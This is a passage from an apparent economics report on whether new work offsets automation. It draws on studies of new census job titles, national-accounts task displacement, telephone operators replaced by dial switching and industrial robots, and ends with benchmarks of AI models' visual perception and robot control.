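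This makes it harder for displaced workers to move into new work. A factory worker in 1950 could find new specialties on the factory floor, but for a clerk whose job disappears today, many of the new titles require a degree and many of the others pay less than the old job did.

### What new work pays

In 2011–2023, holders of new titles earned about 17 per cent more than other workers. Most of the difference arises because well-paid occupations gain more titles. Between workers in the same occupation the difference is 2.7 per cent, and it falls to 1.8 per cent after allowing for education, age, other personal characteristics, industry and county. In 1950 the difference was 9 per cent with no controls and 1.4 per cent with all of them. Lin had estimated a premium of around 30 per cent or more for 1990 and 2000, but could not tell which workers within an occupation held the new titles.

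Autor and colleagues then separated titles that arose from new technology, such as "database administrator", from those that did not, such as "conference planner". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to sort some 28,000 titles, and it put 55 per cent in the technology group. When they sorted a sample of 100 by hand, their labels matched the model's 95 per cent of the time. Before controls, workers with technology-linked titles earn 57 per cent more than people in old work, and holders of other new titles earn about 1 per cent more. After all controls, the premiums are 3.9 per cent for technology-linked titles and 1.0 per cent for other new titles.

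The premium also depends on how recently a title entered the index. The figures in the table below compare people at work in 2011–2023 with people whose titles already existed in 1970.

| Titles introduced | All new work, no controls | All new work, with controls | Technology-linked, with controls | Other new work, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | 19.7% | −0.8% | 0.2% | −1.3% |
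| 1980–2000 | 16.3% | 1.6% | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2018 | 15.1% | 4.8% | 9.6% | 3.1% |

Of the three groups, the newest titles pay best once controls are added. Without controls the order is reversed, because titles from the 1970s, the oldest group, are concentrated in well-paid occupations.

Autor and colleagues take this as a sign that new skills are scarce at first and become common later. They acknowledge that the figures also fit another reading, in which recent titles were better paid from the outset and will stay so. They reply that the pattern appears in both technology-linked and other work, and they find it hard to see why newer titles of both kinds would be intrinsically better paid. One possible reason is that occupations keep dividing into narrower specialties, each needing more training, but the scarcity explanation is simpler.

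They also conclude that the premium lasts longer for technology-linked titles, but the table supports this only modestly. Technology-linked titles from 1980–2000 still pay 4 per cent more, but the premium on those from the 1970s has almost disappeared.

It is also unclear whether new work makes people more valuable or attracts people who would earn more anyway. Autor and colleagues followed 1.8 million workers from the 1940 census to the 1950 one. Those who had held a new title in 1940 earned 1 per cent more in 1950 than similar workers, even after allowing for whether they were still in new work. The gap fell to 0.7 per cent, barely distinguishable from zero, after also allowing for their 1940 wage. Of those in new work in 1940, 19 per cent were in new work in 1950, against 7 per cent of the others, and many of that 19 per cent had switched to a newer title. This could mean that new work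 teaches skills that carry over, or that adaptable people look for it.

### Inventions that add titles and inventions that take over tasks

New work appears alongside automation. To learn whether the same inventions cause both, Autor and colleagues, in the 2024 study, compared the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of every occupation. The first was the Labor Department's account of the tasks that workers do. If a patent closely resembled this account, they classed the invention as automating, because it might do those tasks. The second was the occupation's list of titles in the census index, which describes what the occupation supplies. If a patent resembled this list, they classed the invention as augmenting, because it might make the occupation's output better or more varied.

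A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counts as automating the work of mail handlers, while a 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails counts as augmenting the occupation that includes nail technicians. One invention can do both, as with a system for securing data that augments computer scientists and automates some of the work of office machine operators. Occupations with many patents of one kind tend to have many of the other, with a correlation of 0.74 for 1980–2018, so the method has to rely on cases where the two differ.

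Occupations with 10 per cent more augmenting patents gained about 2 per cent more new titles over a decade. Automating patents made no reliable difference to the number of new titles. Autor and colleagues got similar results when they used only the changes in patenting that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier. This makes it less likely that growing occupations simply attracted both inventors and new titles.

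Demand, as well as invention, affects how many new titles appear. Occupations exposed to competition from Chinese imports gained fewer titles after 1990, and those that benefited from changes in the age of the population gained more. Autor and colleagues (2026) also studied counties where the US government paid for large factories during the Second World War. By 1950 the share of workers in new titles was 0.35 percentage points higher in these counties than in similar counties that had not received such a factory. There had been no difference in 1940. The effect is small compared with the average of 7.2 per cent, but it shows that policy can increase the supply of new work.

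In the 2024 study, Autor and colleagues also found that 10 per cent more augmenting patents raised employment in an occupation by about 0.4 per cent over a decade, while 10 per cent more automating patents lowered it by about the same amount. They conclude that the negative effect of automation has grown since about 1980, but the positive effect of augmentation has not.

That conclusion is firmer in some estimates than in others. In the simple comparisons, 10 per cent more automating patents went with 0.03 per cent less employment growth per decade before 1980 and 0.20 per cent less afterwards, a change that is unlikely to be due to chance. In the estimates based on earlier breakthroughs, which are better evidence of cause, the figures are 0.28 and 0.51 per cent. But the pre-1980 figure is so imprecise that the true effect in that period could have been zero or larger than the effect since.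 Autor and colleagues call their measures "too novel to warrant definitive conclusions" about acceleration.

The comparison is also between occupations within the same industry. It can show that heavily automated occupations declined relative to others, but not whether overall demand for labour fell, since cheaper production may have raised employment everywhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that new tasks have fallen behind automation since 1987 is still better evidence on the overall balance. The two studies use quite different data, so their agreement on the direction of change is more persuasive than either result alone.

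### Whether new work is appearing more slowly

The direct counts seem to suggest that new work has appeared at a steady pace. In 1950, 7.2 per cent of workers held titles introduced in the previous two decades. The recent figure, which covers about five decades, is 18.3 per cent, close to the 18.0 per cent expected at the same pace (7.2 × 2.5). Autor and colleagues make this calculation but warn that it does not prove new work is as common now as it was then, because employment in new titles is unlikely to accumulate at a constant rate.

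The warning matters because the bias could run either way. If a new title typically gains workers for forty years, the titles of the 1970s had much longer to grow by 2011–2023 than the titles of the 1930s had by 1950, and equal measured rates would mean that new work was appearing more slowly. If titles typically grow for ten years and then fade, many of those from the 1970s would have disappeared by 2011–2023, and equal measured rates would mean that new work was appearing faster.

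Earlier researchers got lower numbers for more recent periods, but their methods differed. Lin estimated that 8.5 per cent of workers in 1980 held titles missing from the 1965 catalogue, 8.2 per cent in 1990 held titles missing from the 1977 one, and 4.4 per cent in 2000 held titles added since 1990. Lin warned against comparing the three figures because the intervals differ in length and because he had to switch from the Labor Department's catalogue to the census index for the last one.

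The smallest figure comes from *Industrial Renewal in the 21st Century* (Berger and Frey, 2014), which estimated that only 0.5 per cent of American workers in 2010 were in industries that had not existed in 2000. Berger and Frey counted only industries that arose from new technology, such as wind farms and social networking, which left 71 of more than 22,000 industry titles. Their count therefore misses new work in existing industries, such as a hospital's first specialist in medical data. The figure helps correct the idea that young technology companies directly employ many people, but it is little help in judging how often old industries create new specialties.

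Counting the titles decade by decade would also be misleading, because the Bureau has not updated the index evenly. It added very few titles in 1990 and 2010, which Autor and colleagues attribute to administrative priorities. A plot of titles per decade would therefore show two sharp drops in the creation of new work that probably never happened. To avoid this, they merge the 1990 additions with those of 2000, and the 2010 additions with those of 2018.

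The best evidence of a slowdown comes from the link between patents and titles, because it compares occupations and so depends less on how thoroughly the Bureau updated the index in a given decade. Autor and colleagues found that 10 per cent more augmenting patents led to about 2.6 per cent more new titles in 1940–1980 and about 1.4 per cent more in 1980–2018, which they say "hints" at a slowdown. These estimates mean that each augmenting invention now adds fewer specialties, but new titles could still have appeared as fast as ever if there were enough such inventions.

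### What the index leaves out

The Bureau does not systematically remove titles that have fallen out of use, since someone may report them again. The index therefore counts new work but not lost work, and Autor and colleagues say it is unsuitable for measuring obsolescence. If machines eliminated a thousand specialties in a decade and people took up a hundred new ones, the index would show only the hundred additions.

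The index also misses new tasks that machines do from the start, because only people fill in census forms. Autor and colleagues think it quite plausible that automating inventions create such tasks, but say they cannot measure them. The number of new titles can therefore hold steady even when machines do nearly all the new tasks. Suppose one invention creates ten new tasks and people get all ten, each as a recognised specialty. A later invention creates a hundred, and people again get ten. The index gains ten titles each time, though people's share of the new tasks has fallen from all of them to a tenth.

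The index also doesn't record the abilities that a job requires. For example, "Remotely piloted vehicle controller" entered it in 1980 as a new specialty, but the work involves watching a display, judging distances and steering, which pilots had been doing for decades. A machine that could see and steer well enough would threaten both jobs. Finding out how many new titles are vulnerable in this way requires breaking them down into capabilities and testing machines on each.

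Renamed work is a smaller problem, since Autor and colleagues removed the obvious cases by hand. But their rules count a new professional or educational requirement as new work. An occupation may gain a title when employers or state boards begin to require a certificate, even if its members do much the same work as before. This inflates the count by an unknown amount.

The most recent edition used in these studies is from 2018. Someone who called themselves a prompt engineer in 2023 would be counted under the most similar older title, so the 18.3 per cent figure cannot include any work that generative AI has created. Autor and colleagues suggest that researchers could find new specialties sooner by searching the written descriptions directly instead of waiting for the Bureau to revise its list.

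### Whether scarce expertise answers the objection

The argument that new work protects people from automation depends on scarce expertise, not on the number of job titles. In a summary of the 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues call new work "a central mechanism for maintaining and extending the value of human expertise". Their evidence is the wage premium, so anyone raising the objection has to explain that premium.

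Workers with technology-linked titles from 2000–2018 earned almost 10 per cent more than similar workers in the same occupations. Employers would have had no reason to pay this premium if machines could already do the new tasks as well and as cheaply as people. Unless these workers would have earned as much anywhere, they could do something that neither machines nor most other workers could do at the time. This answers part of the objection, since the new titles were more than new names for work that machines were about to absorb.

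But only a minority of workers in new titles earn a large premium. Technology-linked titles of all ages account for about a third of new work, down from nearly half in 1950, and for 6 per cent of all workers. The other workers in new titles, 12 per cent of all workers, earn about 1 per cent more than comparable people in old work, which is weak evidence of scarcity. Much of the new work in the index is ordinary work that has become common enough to be listed separately.

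The fading of the premium is harder to interpret. If it fades because more people learn the skill, as when typing went from a specialty to something most office workers could do, people still do the work. If it fades because employers need the skill less, machines may be the reason, and the objection would then be right about what eventually happens to new work. Autor and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the two explanations.

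The number of people in each title could help to show whether a skill is spreading or demand for it is falling. Pay should fall relative to other work in both cases, but employment should rise in the first and fall in the second. The written job descriptions would allow researchers to follow employment in each title from year to year. For now the only clue comes from the search of digitised books, in which mentions of a new title typically fall by 20 to 50 per cent in the three to five decades after it enters the index. This is poor evidence that the jobs themselves declined, because writers may lose interest in a trade that has become familiar.

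Even on the favourable reading, people keep their advantage only while new specialties appear faster than the skills in old ones become common. Autor and colleagues accept this, and say the effect lasts only with continual innovation and training. Their data suggest that technology-linked expertise kept some extra value for two decades or more when the main threat was other people learning the same skill. Machines that learn new specialties quickly would shorten that period, but titles that entered the index by 2018 are too old to show whether this has begun.

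## Records of past automation by industry and occupation

The census index records new specialties but not lost ones, so on its own it can't show whether new work is keeping up with automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much work Americans lost to machines and gained from new tasks between 1947 and 2017, using national accounts, which give each industry's output and what it paid its workers.

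### Lost and new tasks in the national accounts

Acemoglu and Restrepo start with the country's total pay per person. It grows when output per person grows (the productivity effect). It also changes when spending moves towards industries that pay more of their income to workers, or when the cost of labour changes relative to that of machinery. They attribute whatever these three factors don't explain to a change in the tasks people do.

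They work out this remainder one industry at a time. Suppose an industry's labour share falls from 60 to 57 per cent over five years, a drop of 5 per cent, while labour becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to machinery, after allowing for productivity. At their preferred value of σ, 0.8, the change in relative costs should have raised the labour share by about 0.8 per cent. The industry's tasks must therefore have shifted against workers by about 5.8 per cent, and they count all of this shift as displacement. If an industry's labour share rises by more than relative costs can explain, they count the excess as reinstatement. They then add up the industries, giving more weight to those that pay more of the country's wages.

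| Average change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay per head | +2.5% | +1.33% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |

New tasks almost exactly offset the labour displaced by automation in the four decades before 1987. After that they fell short by 0.35 percentage points a year, which reduced the demand for labour by about 10 per cent over thirty years. Manufacturing fared much worse, with displacement of about 1.1 per cent a year, or roughly 30 per cent over the period.

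However, pay slowed mainly because output per head grew more slowly. Growth in total pay per head fell by 1.17 points between the two periods. Slower growth in output per head accounts for 0.86 points of this, and the change in the balance between lost and new tasks for about 0.34. The two causes are hard to separate, because a shortage of new tasks would slow productivity too.

Acemoglu and Restrepo think inventors may have run short of ideas for new tasks, but they consider changed incentives a more likely explanation. The American tax code subsidises equipment through credits and fast write-offs while taxing employment, and government support for long-term research has declined. If they are right, the shortfall since 1987 is partly a result of policy.

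### What the remainder hides

The method assumes that within any five years an industry either automates or creates new tasks, but not both. In practice the same technology often does both. NBER's summary of the research, *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019), gives the example of the internet, which probably reduced the demand for corporate librarians while creating work for search engine optimisers. If a publishing industry lost librarians and gained optimisers in the same five years, its labour share might not change, and the method would record neither displacement nor reinstatement.

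The estimates of gross flows are therefore minimums. Acemoglu and Restrepo repeated the calculation with yearly changes and got larger figures for both effects, with the same pattern over time. But yearly data still miss losses and gains that cancel out within a year or between companies in the same industry.

The net figure does not have this problem, because whatever the method misses adds equally to automation and to new tasks. It is less certain how much of the change after 1987 came from each. If the hidden flows were 0.12 points a year larger after 1987 than before, new tasks were appearing as fast as before and automation had sped up by more than the table suggests. If they were 0.22 points smaller, automation had not sped up and the whole change came from new tasks appearing more slowly. The patent evidence suggests that automation has eliminated more jobs since about 1980, which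 gives some support to the idea that it sped up, but this evidence is too imprecise to settle the matter.

The remainder might also reflect something other than tasks, so Acemoglu and Restrepo compared it with direct measures of technology across 61 industries. Industries that installed more robots, or had more routine jobs in 1990, had larger shifts against workers. Industries that employed more people in occupations with many new job titles had shifts in workers' favour. New titles therefore go with new tasks, but they are a weak guide to where people are gaining them, since they account for only about 12 per cent of the differences between industries, compared with 18 per cent for robots.

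### Why labour's share has fallen since 2000

Labour's share of income has fallen in many industrialised countries since the early 2000s, most steeply in the United States, where it fell by about a tenth. If automation caused the fall, its size measures how far new work has fallen behind; otherwise, the decomposition probably overstates displacement.

Cheaper equipment is one rival explanation for the fall in labour's share of income, but most economists think the economy as a whole cannot easily substitute machinery for labour, in which case cheaper machines should take a smaller share of income. Autor and colleagues argue that standard models can produce so large a fall only if substitution is much easier than economists generally believe. Task-based models avoid this problem because a machine can completely replace people in one task, even if people are hard to replace in others.

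Trade is another possible explanation for the shift in tasks. Imports of finished goods can close factories without changing the share of income that the remaining ones pay in wages, and Acemoglu and Restrepo find no relation between Chinese imports and the shift in an industry's tasks. Offshoring matters more, because a company that moves its most labour-intensive steps abroad pays a smaller share of its income in wages at home. But it affected different industries from those that automated most, so allowing for it hardly changes the link between automation and the shift in tasks. The move from manufacturing to services also explains little, since both sectors pay similar shares of their income in wages.

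Market power is harder to rule out. Suppose a company earns 100 and pays 60 in wages, then faces less competition and raises its prices until its income is 110. Its labour share falls from 60 to about 55 per cent, and the decomposition would count this as displacement even though the company had automated nothing. The same would happen if employers gained power to hold wages down. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge both possibilities and leave them to later research.

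Market power alone would not explain why the shift against workers was larger in industries with more robots and routine work. But robots and routine work each account for less than a fifth of the differences between industries, so other causes could explain much of the variation. Automation is probably responsible for a good part of the fall, especially in manufacturing, but the evidence does not support attributing the whole tenth to it.

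### The telephone operators

A study of a single occupation can show who lost work and where they went next, which industry accounts do not. In 1920 about 2 per cent of American working women were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Most worked for AT&T, which ran much of the telephone network and was the country's largest employer. Between 1920 and 1940 the company replaced operators on local calls with switches that callers controlled by turning a dial, in more than half of its network.

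Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that adopted mechanical telephone switching at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross dated each switch from company records and newspaper reports, then compared census records for 261 cities that had switched by 1940 with those for about 2,600 that had not. All the cities had populations of up to 100,000 in 1920. Larger cities switched earlier, so the comparison allowed for differences in size.

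When a city switched to automatic telephone exchanges, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. This removed nearly 2 per cent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T recruited.

National totals do not show this. The country had about 140,000 telephone operators in 1920 and 194,000 in 1940, including those at private switchboards in hotels, hospitals and other firms. The number rose because telephone use was growing and operators still had to handle long-distance calls. But the occupation largely closed to newcomers, and its workforce aged. Young women from AT&T's usual recruiting group made up 69 per cent of operators in the telephone industry in 1920 and 28 per cent in 1940.

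#### Women who already had the job

Historians find it hard to follow women from one census to the next because most changed their names on marriage. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore used family trees that people had posted on the genealogy website FamilySearch to trace about 27,000 operators over ten years. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

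Operators in cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later, a reduction of about a third. Few found other jobs in the telephone industry. Those older than 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women of all ages who still had jobs, operators from these cities were 10 points more likely to have moved into a lower-paying occupation, and typical pay in their occupations was about 5 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.

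In 1933 the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor reported on a survey of 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked elsewhere, in shops, offices and factories or at private switchboards. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of the operators had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

#### Women who came later

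Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The switch had no detectable effect on their employment rate, with an estimated change of 0.03 percentage points and a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 points, so this result does not quite rule out that none of them was replaced. That is unlikely, though, because employment in other occupations grew by about as much as telephone work shrank.

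| Share of young working women employed as | Change after the switch (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 |

Women aged 21 to 25 moved in similar numbers into secretarial work, which paid about as well as the switchboard, and restaurant work, which paid less. Those aged 16 to 20 went mainly into restaurants. New entrants were as likely to be employed as before, but the typical pay of the occupations in which young women worked fell by about 1 per cent, and by about 2 per cent for those aged 16 to 20.

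Cheaper telephone calls cannot explain the recovery, because local charges usually rose after the switch to dialling. Dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Dial switching was therefore close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a so-so technology, which they expect to hurt workers.

Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients, for example, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in this period. This is a modest form of reinstatement, because women were doing an old task, taking notes, in new workplaces.

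The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, because employment would also have held up if women had crowded into other jobs and driven down pay. Feigenbaum and Gross find no sign of lower wages, but the census first recorded wages in 1940, and their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

### Robots and new machinery

Studies of more recent machines have reached different conclusions about whether they reduce employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied industrial robots, which firms can program for several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and assembly. They divided the United States into commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from the industries it already had and how quickly those industries adopted robots in Europe, where firms were ahead.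 Using European adoption makes it less likely that a problem specific to American industry caused both the robot adoption and the job losses. The exposed zones had shown no unusual trends between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread.

Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers in an American commuting zone lowered the share of adults in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 per cent. That is about six jobs per robot, including jobs in shops and construction that depended on factory workers' spending. The national effect is smaller because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate it at 0.2 percentage points and 0.42 per cent, or 3.3 jobs per robot, though these figures depend on their model of trade between zones. American firms added about one robot per thousand workers over the period, so this is also roughly the total national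 effect.

Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants*, studied European Union subsidies for new machinery, including robots and computer-controlled machine tools, at small and medium-sized firms in Finland between 1994 and 2018. They compared firms that won a grant with closely matched firms that applied and failed. Winners employed more people afterwards, and the mix of skills in their workforce did not change.

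Part of the disagreement comes from what the firms wanted the machines for. Hirvonen and colleagues analysed the text of the applications and found that most of the money supported expansion, such as launching a new product, rather than the automation of existing work. An earlier version of the research, *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (2022), builds its theory on this difference between technology that changes what a firm makes and technology that changes how it makes things. The American robot study fits this distinction, since it found no job losses from computers or other equipment.

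The studies also measure different things. A Finnish firm that grows may take customers from a rival that then cuts jobs, and a comparison of grant winners with unsuccessful applicants misses those cuts if the rival never applied. *Automation Firm Size and Skill Groups* describes this risk for firms that do not adopt new technology. A study of a whole commuting zone includes local rivals and the shops where dismissed workers used to spend their wages. A grant also gives a firm money, which helps it expand regardless of what it buys.

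Both results can therefore be true. Autor and colleagues cite the Finnish research and a 2021 paper by Curtis and colleagues as prominent exceptions to the usual link between new technology and a falling labour share. These studies show that buying machines need not reduce a firm's employment, but they are not evidence that the economy replaces the jobs lost to robots.

### How long recovery took, and for whom

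Each city's telephone network changed over to automatic switching in a few minutes, after two or three years of preparation, but adoption across cities was slow. Inventors had developed a working automatic switch in the early 1890s, yet AT&T did not begin adopting it until the late 1910s, and the last exchanges changed over only in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross say that much of the delay arose because AT&T first had to reorganise the many other activities that depended on operators. Smaller cities also had to wait until the equipment became cheap enough or their networks grew.

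High turnover limited the harm to telephone operators in each city. Up to 40 per cent of them left each year, and at that rate a company that stopped hiring would have had about 22 per cent of its staff after three years without dismissing anyone. In an occupation that 5 per cent of workers leave each year, the same reduction would take about thirty years. Where people stay in their jobs for decades, rapid automation has to displace existing workers, the group that did badly in the telephone case.

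Other work had, on average, replaced the lost jobs for new entrants by the censuses that followed the switch, but censuses were ten years apart, so it is hard to say exactly how soon. Ten years was not long enough for women who had been operators to recover. New work appeared fairly quickly only when other employers were hiring. Recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities, where employers mostly hired men, and the switch reduced young women's employment in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest.

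Adjustment across whole industries has taken longer. As American farms mechanised between 1850 and 1870, hired workers' share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 per cent, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo. Workers' share of income in industry rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent in 1890, offsetting the fall. The contrast is probably overstated because these figures leave out farmers' own earnings, but the recovery took decades and happened largely outside farming.

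The shortfall of new tasks relative to displacement that began in 1987 had not closed thirty years later. Even if new tasks had returned to their earlier rate of 0.47 per cent a year, displacement at 0.70 per cent would still have exceeded them by 0.23 percentage points a year. The robot study's main estimates end in 2007 and show no recovery by then.

The operators' successors recovered relatively fast partly because the dial switch could do so little. According to a 1946 government report, employers wanted operators with good hearing and eyesight, quick hands, legible handwriting, simple arithmetic skills, a pleasant voice and patience with irritable customers. The switch connected calls without most of these abilities, so restaurants and offices still needed people who had them. A machine that could also hear, write and deal politely with customers would have threatened the jobs these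 women moved into as well as the one they lost.

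## Tests of machine capabilities against human ones

Today's machines can do far more of a telephone operator's work than the dial switch could. Many of them run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models can also interpret pictures, write programs and operate other software, including the software that moves robots. To test how far such machines have the capabilities that old and new jobs require, researchers can give them tasks that people already do.

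### One success and sixteen

Test scores can mislead about a machine's ability to do a job, because most tests count a single success and a job requires consistent success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference with 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill with different details, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

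The table gives results for five of the models. The 16 tries are four at each of the four questions in a group.

| Model | Right at least once in 16 tries | Right on a single try | Right 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 100% | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 100% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |
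| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 98.8% | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Even Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, looks almost perfect if one success in 16 attempts is enough. Such a model may augment the work of someone who can recognise a good answer. To replace that worker, a machine has to be right nearly every time, or make mistakes that cost less than the wage it saves.

Small differences in accuracy on a single try become large ones over many. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one try and by 29.4 when all 16 must be right. The gap would be wider if errors fell at random. GPT-6.2 Astra, which is right 97.8 per cent of the time on one try, would then get 16 in a row right only about 70 per cent of the time. It managed 92 per cent because its errors cluster on a few questions.

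Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the other half from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others. An employer can learn not to give the machine tasks it consistently fails. Intermittent failures are harder to manage because they occur in work the machine has done correctly before.

Four people answered one question from each group with pen and paper, usually in about a minute, and got 91 per cent right. On a single try, the best models did better than a typical person. Kelly and colleagues dropped questions that fewer than three of the four people solved, which makes people look better in this comparison. They also kept only questions that at least one AI model got wrong while they were writing the test, which makes models look worse, though nearly all the models in the final comparison are newer than the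 ones they used for this.

Nobody put the same question to the same person repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the machines' well-documented inconsistency. If people's errors fell at random, someone who was right 91 per cent of the time would answer correctly 16 times in a row about one time in five. Real people would probably do better, since someone who can count mugs once can usually do it again.

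### Perception

Drivers, nurses, cooks, welding inspectors and fruit sorters all need to interpret what they see. This was the models' main weakness in the test by Kelly and colleagues, where about 73 per cent of wrong answers came from misreading a picture. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). These shares are approximate because an AI model classified the errors, and a second model assigned the same cause in only 84 per cent of cases.

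In 40 per cent of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, repeatedly caused errors.

Letting a model reason for longer does little to improve its answers to visual questions. With more reasoning, the share of questions Gemini 4 Carbon got right in all 16 tries rose from 55 to 98 per cent for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 per cent for visual ones. This makes sense if the model loses detail when it first processes the image, because more reasoning cannot recover it.

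New versions of the models are improving much faster. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 31 per cent of visual questions correctly on all 16 tries, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so for 62 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored 74 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 90 per cent. Jobs that are safe from automation only because machines miscount overlapping objects will probably not stay safe for long.

People still see more reliably than most models. On the full set of candidate questions, before those that people found hard were removed, people did best on vision, at 84 per cent, and logical deduction was among their worst skills. Models almost always solved the logical deductions and did worst at counting objects and reading text in images. The questions ask about single still pictures, whereas a nurse on a ward or a driver in traffic has to notice things without being asked about them, which is a different and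 probably harder skill.

### Coordination of movement

Surgeons, cleaners, electricians and warehouse pickers must control their hands and bodies. Researchers test machines on this skill in simulation, with real robot arms and, occasionally, in working factories.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The test covered ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and programs it had written. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a room with different lighting, layout and details.

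OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Success varied sharply by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. But in 90 attempts the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and no model put any laundry into the washing machine.

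Results with real robots are similar. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) covers a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which AI models controlled a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first model to tie a knot in a rope and the first to unfold a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

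Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's model of that name in November. It is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movement. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese technology report, the model closes the lid of a toolbox 93 per cent of the time, a task the earlier model always failed. Its success rate rose from 29 to 75 per cent at taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table, and from 0 to 52 per cent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

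Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany that picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and put them in the right places for assembly. One model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

The 96 per cent success rate is hard to compare with a worker's. Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the robots worked or the speed of the line, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) pointed out. If the figure refers to single brackets, the robot would fill a tray of 20 without a mistake only about 44 per cent of the time, and someone would have to stand by to correct the other trays.

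Robots have begun to improve much faster. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 per cent in the following three months. Language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. Playground runs the leaderboard and evaluates models for their developers, so it has a stake in the subject, but the results from XDOF are consistent with its findings.

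Playground calculates that, if the pace of a recent three-month period holds, the top system will complete 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark within a year, taking minutes and costing about $12 for each. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from. Even if the forecast is right, $12 is a lot to pay for a task that a person finishes in a minute or two. People could keep such work simply because they cost less, just as a cleaner can cost less than a laundry robot.

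How well a model does also depends on how engineers connect it to the robot. Anthropic's researchers found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained to move the robot. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, adds that language models controlling robots respond slowly because they think between commands, and may be less reliable than established robotic systems. People remain better at handling cloth and other soft objects, using tools that press against things, and doing both quickly.

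### Coordination between workers

Site managers, dispatchers and senior nurses arrange other people's work, which requires remembering who is doing what and judging when to step in. Fewer tests measure these skills, and the clearest findings are already old.

In 2024 researchers at Meta published PARTNR, a set of simulated household tasks for two partners to share. A person paired with a language model needed 1.5 times as many steps as two people working together, and 1.1 times as many as one person working alone. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) quotes the PARTNR researchers' diagnosis of "poor coordination and failures in task tracking and recovery from errors".

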